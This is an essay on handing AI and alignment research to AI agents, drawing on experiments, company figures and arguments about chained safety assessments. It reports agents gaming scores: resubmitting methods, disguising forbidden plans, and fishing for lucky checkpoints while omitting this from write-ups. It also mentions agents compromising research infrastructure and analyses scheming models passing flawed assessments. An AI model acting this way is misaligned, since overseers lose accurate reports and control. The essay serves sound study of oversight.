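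This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, because the people could not run experiments or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

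The best human idea and the best agent method for deception were similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave to a neutral question. The agents' method also used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The human proposal included a check against increased hedging, because a model that stopped expressing beliefs "would look safer while being less honest". That researcher had answered the developer's question of whether a dodge is honest before any training began.

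Attempts to cheat were less of a problem than in the first experiment. Before each training run, a monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Afterward, an automated monitor searched the records of all 1,601 runs and found cheating in 39 (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the final methods came from these 39 runs. However, the 2.4% includes only the attempts the monitor caught, often because the agents described them openly in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

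### What people stopped specifying

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People | People |
| Tests and scores | People built three sets of tasks | People chose and checked existing benchmarks |
| Starting direction | People gave each agent a vague one | Agents |
| Workflow | Agents | People set the main steps |
| Methods and experiments | Agents | Agents |
| Rules | People | People |

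In both experiments, people no longer had to specify the methods, and they would have gained little by doing so. While developing the first experiment, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than with none, because the sequence made them do full training runs even when a quick test could have shown that an idea was hopeless. Detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance also led to much worse results, but that trial didn't show whether detailed ideas from human experts would help.

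In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested this directly by comparing 30 runs that started from the human researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were about the same. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting directions had been very useful in the first experiment. The newer agents had a more capable model and a survey of earlier research, either of which could explain the change.

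The agents still relied on human ideas in another way. On the problem of caving in to users, 98% of their methods used versions of one published technique. They had learned earlier findings from the literature, so nobody had to explain them.

The agents had less freedom over their workflow in the second experiment. They had to write a short paper describing each method before seeing its results, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. These steps made it easier for people to understand what the agents had done and harder for the agents to change their account afterwards, without prescribing how to solve the problem.

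Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 454* that agents able to propose good research directions would remove "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", referring to the first experiment. In the second experiment, agents worked without research directions from humans, but people still chose the ten failures, defined each one, selected the benchmarks, decided how to combine the scores, and ruled out certain methods. People had also built the tasks and disqualified the shortcuts in the first experiment.

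The agents' instructions were short by comparison. The hallucination instructions require a model answering from a document to assert only what the document supports, while staying useful. They then list the benchmarks, the model's current scores, and a brief hint for improving each score. They also include a warning that refusing, hedging or always rejecting a claim will not help. Most of the specification is in the benchmarks, which average about 200 test examples each.

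### How much work the evaluations took

Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. The bottleneck could move this way even if people spent no more time on evaluations than before.

Neither team reports how long its evaluations took, but the second paper gives enough detail for a rough estimate. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that the responses showed the failure itself rather than confusion about the task. Three to five benchmarks for each failure, plus a hidden one, makes 40 to 60 in total, or 2,000 to 3,000 items to read. At two to five minutes per item, this would take one person about 70 to 250 hours, or two to six working weeks. Reading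 rejected benchmarks, writing the rules and setting up the audits would add to that.

In the ten main runs, 50 agents worked for at most 48 hours each, or at most 2,400 hours in total. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so the total would be under $10,000, not counting the graphics chips. At the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers, checking the benchmarks would have cost about $10,000 to $38,000, probably more than running the agents.

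Far more work had gone into the benchmarks before the experiment began. They draw on 29 earlier publications, the oldest of which is a 2004 study of whether employers treat job applicants differently because of their names. If each publication took only half a person-year, the total would be more than 14 person-years. But delegation did not create this work, since people would also have needed the benchmarks to test their own methods. Many other projects can use the benchmarks too, and each new use reduces the share of the work that counts toward any one project.

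The new work was mainly protecting the scores. The researchers had to hide test data from the agents, monitor the agents' code and search their records for cheating. A human team would need some of this too, but probably much less. Chen and colleagues have released their system, so others won't have to build it again. If another failure has suitable benchmarks, checking four to six of them would take about 7 to 25 hours by the same estimate. Writing a definition as well would bring the human work to a few days, and the agents can then try 150 methods in two days. For failures like these, delegation has clearly reduced the total human effort.

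The benchmarks need renewing because a benchmark is useless for this purpose once a model gets nearly everything right. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%. Newly discovered or very rare failures may have no benchmark. Some alignment research has no usable score because people can't reliably judge its results.

In the first posted version of the second paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance, which reflects the human part of the evaluation. A benchmark applies the same rule to every method, but fallible people chose that rule, as well as the capability check that allowed a loss of 12 points.

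### Agents that design evaluations

Agents can also help find the gaps in an evaluation. The agents' shortcuts in the first experiment showed the researchers what their tasks had failed to rule out, much as Amazon's model checker found failures that engineers had missed. Jan Leike, a member of the first team, suggests in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers could write a scoring guide for a less measurable area, let agents optimise it, and refine it until it is hard to exploit. This works as long as people can recognise a bad result when they see it. Leike warns that with more capable systems, the process could feel like optimising an evaluation "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

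Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. People would supply only the examples. The tool would have to work out what the examples have in common, and it could get this wrong. If all the examples of deception happened to involve money, the evaluation might test only for lies about money.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes AutoBenchmark, a system in which an agent builds a benchmark from start to finish. The agent writes down what the benchmark should measure, considers several ways to measure it, gathers sources, and creates the tasks and grading rules. Other agents attempt the tasks. A language model then judges the benchmark for correctness, feasibility, usefulness and construct validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to).

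Such a system could save most of the weeks that people now spend building and checking tests. It could produce a valid honesty benchmark for either view of dodging, but the developer would still have to choose which view to use.

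## What people still decide at laboratories that use research agents

In Anthropic's two experiments, people set the problem, the scoring and the rules before the agents started. Researchers at AI companies mostly give agents pieces of a larger project whose goals change as results come in. OpenAI has published detailed figures on this kind of work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

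To see what its researchers delegate, OpenAI used a classification by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. It divides AI research into six phases:

| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training, tests, hardware, and serving models to users |
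| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments and other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had worked fewer total hours than the people. In January, the agents' largest category of work was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

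The planning share is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An instruction to stop an experiment takes a few tokens, while the code for the experiment may take many thousands. Planning would therefore be a small share of the agents' output even if they made all the decisions.

AI can also influence decisions that people make. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the model what to investigate. When working out a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of the model's answers, and did so more often when the request required more expertise.

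At OpenAI, people can no longer check everything the agents do. Agents work 3.1 hours for every hour a person works, or about 25 hours per eight-hour human day, so a researcher who did nothing but review would have about 19 minutes for each agent-hour. Mistakes in instructions have also become more expensive. The median researcher uses more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. At that rate, spending half an hour clarifying a request can easily save more than it costs.

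### Why people step in

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half. OpenAI published newer figures in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention had risen considerably since the spring:

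| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

People step in for different reasons, and only some of them involve specification. Suppose an agent is testing whether a new mixture of training data makes a model better at coding. If a researcher has to tell the agent that the results are blank because it saved them in the wrong folder, the agent lacked ability. If the researcher adds that the model must not get worse at translation, the request was underspecified. If the researcher looks at the first results and decides to study mathematics instead, the researcher's intent has changed. A more capable agent would find the folder by itself and might guess that translation matters, but it could hardly have known about the switch to mathematics before the researcher did.

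A count of interventions doesn't separate these cases, but differences between tasks give some indication. In the November figures, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. If unclear goals were the main obstacle, serving code should be one of the easier tasks, because engineers can measure its speed and compare its output with the old code's. The low rate suggests that agents often couldn't do the work, although serving code also has to fit into a large existing system, which may have requirements nobody wrote down.

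The September figures may understate how much trouble specification causes, because they leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and those probably include many with vague goals. A researcher who asks for "a better way to visualise these results" may recognise a good answer, but the record may not contain enough for a classifier to determine whether the answer was good.

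The total time people spend helping agents can rise even as agents succeed more often. Suppose a team delegated 100 two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Agents would have completed 23 alone, and the other 77 would have failed or needed help. At October's rate, 54 out of 100 such tasks would fail or need help, but if the team delegated 200, 108 would. OpenAI reports that researchers are delegating more work, and that long and high-level tasks are becoming more common. Human effort per task of a given kind has probably fallen, but total effort may have risen.

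### Tests of whole research projects

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that a researcher had already separated from a larger project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the whole process. In this test, InnovationEval, developed at Epoch AI, agents had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. One agent ran Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model had seen the paper. Each agent had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access.

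On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and some of its gain came from running nearly the same training several times. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar running times and excluded gains from repeated training, the figure fell to 15%. The remaining gain seems to have come from existing methods rather than a new idea. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

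These results show a lack of ability more than a failure of specification, because the agents had a precise goal and could measure their progress toward it. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably read about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, and Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper in a separate run. Even with this knowledge of the method, none of these attempts matched the original result.

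Both of the original agents repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye found it unclear whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. More detail about the goal might not have helped, since the records show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. The researchers had to check every claim themselves.

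In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had rated GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*. That rating is compatible with a score of 15%, because an intern usually gets a defined task from someone else. InnovationEval covers only one human discovery so far. Owen and Bye expect models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

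Agents can benefit a company long before they can run a project alone. A small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

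The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A simple calculation shows what such a speed-up implies for the human share. Suppose that research consists of steps that follow one another, and that a share *h* of the original time went to human decisions that take as long as ever. Even if AI made everything else instantaneous, research could speed up at most this many times:

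1 / h

If research has become twice as fast, the decisions people still make took up at most half of the original time. At the ends of METR's range, speed-ups of 1.1 and 2.9, the limits are about 91% and 34%. Human decisions could therefore have been a small part of the work or most of it.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, could be less than a year away. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic could get twice as fast at raising scores on such tasks without getting better at deciding which scores matter.

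### From detailed rules to five values

Somebody also has to decide how the finished model should behave. OpenAI sets this out in a public document called the Model Spec, which it described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". In October it reorganised the document around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains what OpenAI means by each:

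- Faithfulness to human intent means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. OpenAI treats this as the foundation.
- Harm minimisation means keeping within firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable effects of an action.
- Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is unsure.
- Human agency means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.
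- Care means paying attention to the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A new part of the document explains how a model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context to work out what people want. OpenAI still sets the outer limits and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what the developers allow.

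Dropping a rule can actually reduce how much people have to specify. Suppose a rule required short answers to simple questions, and a newer model gives them without it. People no longer have to write or maintain the rule, or settle its conflicts with other rules. In terms of the earlier calculation, the model's prior already gives short answers a high probability, so the rule would add almost no information. OpenAI could check this by running the model with and without each rule and comparing the answers.

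If behaviour gets worse without the rule, the information in the rule has to come from somewhere else. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the new document and is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles. Any such method needs a way to tell better behaviour from worse. People may have to choose situations, compare responses, or write instructions for a model that does the comparing, which moves the specification into training.

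Moving the specification problem to the laboratory could still save work overall, as Singh and Gulwani's learned ranking did for spreadsheet users. If OpenAI trains a model once to recognise when a short answer is appropriate, millions of users no longer have to ask for one, though users with unusual preferences benefit less.

A written rule has one advantage over trained judgement: people can read it and object to it before anyone builds anything. To find out what a model has learned from training, they have to observe it in many situations and infer the answer. The same difficulty arises with the program that counted slashes, which gave the right results for the wrong reason. People can read five values quickly, but they learn less from them about what a model will do than they would from a list of specific rules.

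A developer who wants a more honest model has to decide whether it may dodge a question. Under the new document, the model should be truthful about what it knows. This could mean that it must state its belief when someone asks, or only that it must not misstate that belief. If a company has asked the model not to discuss the company's finances, faithfulness to intent might favour a dodge, while human agency might favour a plain answer to a customer who needs the information. The five values make it easier to see what is at stake, but they don't settle how much weight each should have in this case.

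Well-chosen examples can settle such conflicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. Suppose a user in an example asks for a fake receipt for a tax return. Honesty, harm minimisation and professional norms are all reasons to refuse, so the example doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict. "Alan Turing" had the same defect as an example for extracting surnames. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, which suggests that OpenAI changed its emphasis more than its policy.

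### A lasting share or the part not yet automated?

The decisions people still make may simply be the next ones AI takes over. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents at OpenAI completed alone rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, rather than an automated intern, by March 2028. It also expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If so, for now people specialise in planning because agents are still worse at it, just as people once specialised in writing code.

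Whether agents catch up depends on research judgement, which includes choosing promising questions, knowing when to abandon an idea, and telling a real effect from a lucky result. In InnovationEval, Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works. A researcher with better judgement might have suspected a fault in the implementation and kept investigating. The repeated training runs also show bad judgement, or at least an unwillingness to use good judgement when it would lower the score.

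Other evidence is more favourable. In Anthropic's second experiment, agents did about as well without researchers' ideas as with them, although they had a score to guide them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's success rates provide little evidence about agents' judgement, because a person had already decided that each task was worth doing.

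A more direct test would be to give people and agents the same fifty research proposals and have each group choose five to fund. Agents could then run all fifty, and the results would show which group had chosen better. This would once have been too expensive, but it becomes practical as experiments take less human labour. The test would still need an agreed measure of a good result. If the measure were a benchmark score, the test would show which group is better at predicting that score, and people would have to decide separately whether a higher score was worth having.

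On the other reading, some decisions will stay with people however capable the agents become. Even if an agent could perfectly predict what OpenAI's leaders would decide about deploying a model, many people would still want a say, since they may disagree with those leaders. OpenAI writes that whether and how to proceed toward self-improving AI must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Better prediction also doesn't help much when people haven't formed a view yet, as with the researcher who switched to mathematics after seeing the first results.

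Both readings can be right, but about different decisions. Choosing which of fifty experiments will most improve a known score is a prediction, and agents can learn to make it. Whether the company should pursue that score depends partly on what people want. Agents can still do much of the preparation for that decision by working out the consequences of each option and pointing out conflicts with earlier decisions. People might then make better decisions in less time, or they might get used to approving whatever the agents recommend.

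People at OpenAI decided to pause some training in the summer of 2026, and whether that decision succeeded depends on what they wanted it to achieve. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it added further restrictions because of preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers could then run Astra only in more secure environments.

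In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, so by these figures the total for the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. This shift did no harm if the restriction was meant to keep Astra in secure environments, but the same restriction would have barely slowed training as a whole, even if every researcher had followed it exactly.

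## Handing the judgement of safety to AI systems

Decisions such as OpenAI's restriction on Astra will get harder as models become more capable and the amount of evidence about them grows. One proposal is to hand this work to AI as well, so that each generation of systems helps align the next and then assesses whether it is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, describe how this could happen. People start with an agent they trust. It works with human researchers on ways to align a more capable agent, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate based on all the evidence of how likely the new agent is to be safe. "Safe" here means that the agent is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective (scheming). If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts the new agent to work, and it joins the team that will assess its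 successor. People do less of the research with every generation. The hope is that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can align it.

Risks add up along such a chain. If each assessment independently has a 2% chance of approving a scheming agent, the chance that at least one of ten assessments does so is about 18%. A single failure could undermine the later assessments, since the scheming agent would then help to assess the next agent.

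The specification is also much vaguer than in earlier cases. People want the next system to be safe, but no theorem, test suite or old program defines what safety requires.

### The client and the expert

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argued that the people who delegate are the main obstacle. The post begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet of paper, at most two lines can be perpendicular to each other. The expert tries to explain the problem, but the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

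A well-meaning expert might ignore the impossible parts of a request and deliver something useful, which is what Rich and Waters wanted from automatic programming. But the expert might also guess the client's preferences wrongly, or deliver something that only looks right. A client who doesn't understand the subject can't tell these results apart, and has the same trouble choosing an expert. With AI, that choice happens during training. People who can't distinguish expert reasoning from confident nonsense will reward both. They also won't notice the mistake, so they won't know to correct it on the next attempt.

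In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. But the text that usually follows such a question on the internet doesn't show whether this plan is good. Developers now train models to answer questions rather than just continue text, so this exact mistake is now less likely. The boss's reasoning would still be wrong, because a model can be mistaken without trying to deceive anyone.

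Better tools help up to a point. Wentworth recalls an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem, but whoever added it had to know which mistake to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to hand over alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves. Even a slightly better understanding will usually help a client catch a few more mistakes.

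### Would the same people succeed with more time?

One commenter objected that if people can't recognise a good solution to the alignment problem, they will fail even if they do all the research themselves. Somebody replied that people who want to outsource the problem have usually avoided thinking hard about it. Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, rejected that description in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*. He thought people should do alignment research now partly to be better able to automate it later.

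Karnofsky then offered the rule of thumb that if today's alignment researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they are also reasonably likely to succeed given many AI systems of roughly human ability. This could fail if future research needs skills that today's best researchers lack, so that they can't assess it, or if the work doesn't divide well among many systems, although AI can speed up sequential steps. Wentworth replied that Karnofsky was a good role model. They agreed about what people should do now but disagreed about how much it would achieve.

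The rule of thumb leaves out that people who spend ten years solving a problem also come to understand it, which helps them judge their own solution. If AI systems did the same work in a month, their supervisors would start with only a month's understanding. Swartout and Balzer described a similar loss in software, where people discover what they want partly by building it. Supervisors could spend longer studying the results, but then the research could go no faster than they could read.

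In a later review of Wentworth's post, another user defended outsourcing on the ground that understanding an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, even someone who had solved alignment couldn't convince anybody else. The results with TiCoder's users also suggest that understanding is easier. The reviewer cautioned that developers could train an AI system to explain its work as clearly as possible, but people who are amateurs at alignment can't test whether that training carries over to alignment research. The reviewer expected some value from outsourcing if developers move one step at a time, reflect at length on each proposal, and have strong guards against deception, which nobody yet knew how to build.

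In another exchange with Karnofsky, Wentworth raised a practical version of the question by asking whether Open Philanthropy could really judge work on things like security and the enforcement of standards. He suspected that it relied mostly on its grantees' background and skills. Karnofsky thought the foundation could hire security experts and assess whether they were improving its security. He also thought it could judge fairly well whether its farm animal welfare grantees had changed who followed which standards.

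Someone can visit a farm to see whether it keeps to a standard, and the manager in Rich and Waters's example could use the new accounting system to find out whether it worked. In both cases, the client doesn't need to understand the expert's job, because they can see the results before a mistake does serious harm.

### How errors survive honest review

Developers can't check whether a very capable AI system would misuse an opportunity to cause serious harm without giving it one. Bowkis and colleagues build on this point to argue that the safety assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

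Researchers can't measure safety directly, so they measure proxies. They test a model's honesty, study weaker models deliberately given a flaw, or look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about a new system. This is a fuzzy task, meaning it has no clear evaluation criteria and experts can reasonably disagree.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nearly everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though few people could define what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues class interpreting safety research as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They cite the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves, as evidence that expert judgement can be wrong for a long time. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments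 in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

Training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain ten errors that reviewers would easily spot and ten that they would probably miss. If training removes nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, the total falls from twenty to ten, but nine of the ten that remain are subtle. The reports have improved, but reviewers may trust them too much because they will find almost nothing wrong with them.

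Human research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI agents to be harder to identify. An agent may make mistakes that no person would make, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing the test to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry, and some of the agents' arguments may eventually rest on concepts that people can't follow.

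In most fields, later experiments or practical use expose such errors, but an overconfident safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake. This matters more when the system can do more harm. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently state their intentions in their written reasoning. While that remains true, developers can learn from many of their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons and examples for their comparison with human research but no measurements, so the size of the difference is unknown.

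Errors spread further when agents invent the metrics they optimise. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people chose the score and could disqualify shortcuts because they knew the experiment's purpose. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually produce their own metrics, with flaws that are harder to spot. Every study that optimises a flawed metric will inherit its flaw. Suppose an agent designs an honesty score that counts dodging a question as honest, and other agents use it to develop fifty training methods. Many of these methods will teach models to dodge, but the agents can truthfully report a higher honesty score for all fifty, and a reader could easily mistake these results for fifty separate confirmations.

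### Ten studies and one assumption

People can also go wrong when they combine studies that are each correct. Suppose ten studies test whether a new model is safe. A safe model passes each one with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model with probability 0.3, so each pass is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent and the model passes them all, the evidence favours safety by:

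0.9¹⁰ / 0.3¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Someone who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being unsafe would now put that chance at about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and in that case an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one. The probability that an unsafe model passes all ten is then:

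0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349

A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, whether or not the assumption holds. The evidence therefore favours safety by only about 10 to 1, so the same person should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 11.

| Studies passed | Odds for safety if independent | Odds with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
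| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10.0 to 1 |

Even a thousand more studies that rely on the same assumption could not push the odds above 10 to 1. A single study that reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would raise the odds to about 100 to 1. If five studies relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had its own 10% chance of being false, the odds would be about 93 to 1. People who supervise automated research should therefore spend more of their time looking for assumptions that the existing studies share, and less reading additional studies.

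An assumption shared by many papers may go unnoticed. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers depend on the same theory of how agents behave, and nobody has noticed the connection. Human researchers share assumptions too, as physicists once did about the aether, but AI agents may also share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data and a training process.

Comparing studies two at a time won't reveal every connection. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match. Any two of these three results are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out fails at the same time.

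One remedy is to draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which conclusions depend on which others. Engineers have proposed such diagrams for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Another remedy is to base the assessment on a few key studies, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which developers would score by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read, but if the original studies shared a false assumption, the condensed version could repeat it and still score very well.

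### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic because people can check a good deal of alignment research by experiment. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only ask whether a number went up. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, or whether the mathematics is correct. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and much thinking about the future, they have to rely on thought and argument rather than experiment or proof. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions.

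The plan is to automate the empirical part of alignment research first. Experiments on AI models run at computer speed, and researchers have direct access to the models' behaviour and internals. Developers would use the automated researchers to run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging conceptual work, and could then use the best methods to automate conceptual research. Carlsmith argues that this isn't circular, since developers wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI system that can do physics.

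The target is also fairly modest, since the automated researcher only has to match the best human experts and people can keep supervising it. If people could build a safe superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this weaker system, which would then help with the remaining work.

Carlsmith describes several experiments that would test methods of judging in cases where somebody knows the right answer but the person doing the judging does not. Developers could leave recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, would try to reach those results with the model's help. Developers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed the mistakes can find them after two AI systems debate the argument. A model trained only on older data could forecast events that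 have since happened.

Companies have commercial reasons to work on the same problem, because they also want to evaluate the business strategies, product designs and biology research that AI produces. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but warns that the solutions may come too late. A company can repeat a failed training run, but a flawed safety case could lead to a disaster before anyone can try again.

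Carlsmith also concedes that the safety case for an automated researcher would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The experiments can improve that judgement, but people need at least a rough version of it before they can trust the automated researcher to improve it. Carlsmith answers that this first judgement may be small enough for people to make largely by themselves, because such a system is much weaker than a superintelligence.

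Formal methods don't remove the need for judgement either. A footnote to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that no formal method can check whether a mathematical definition captures the intuitive idea behind it, which is the same regress that affects specifications written by language models. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers this a large part of the main bottleneck in alignment research. AI can help people think of ways to make a vague concern precise, but in March 2026 Africa did not expect that within 18 months it would replace human judgement of whether the precise version captures the right concern.

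### From tasks people can judge to tasks they can't

One way to extend human judgement is to rely on generalisation. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train a model on level 1 and find that it also does well at level 2. Carlsmith counts this as evidence about how it will do at level 3.

How much evidence a test provides depends on what the model might have learned. One model might learn to give correct answers, and another to give answers its reviewers approve. If the reviewers are always right at levels 1 and 2, the two models behave identically there. The test results are then equally likely under either goal, so even a million questions would not change the goals' relative probabilities. At level 3, where reviewers make mistakes, only the first model still gives correct answers.

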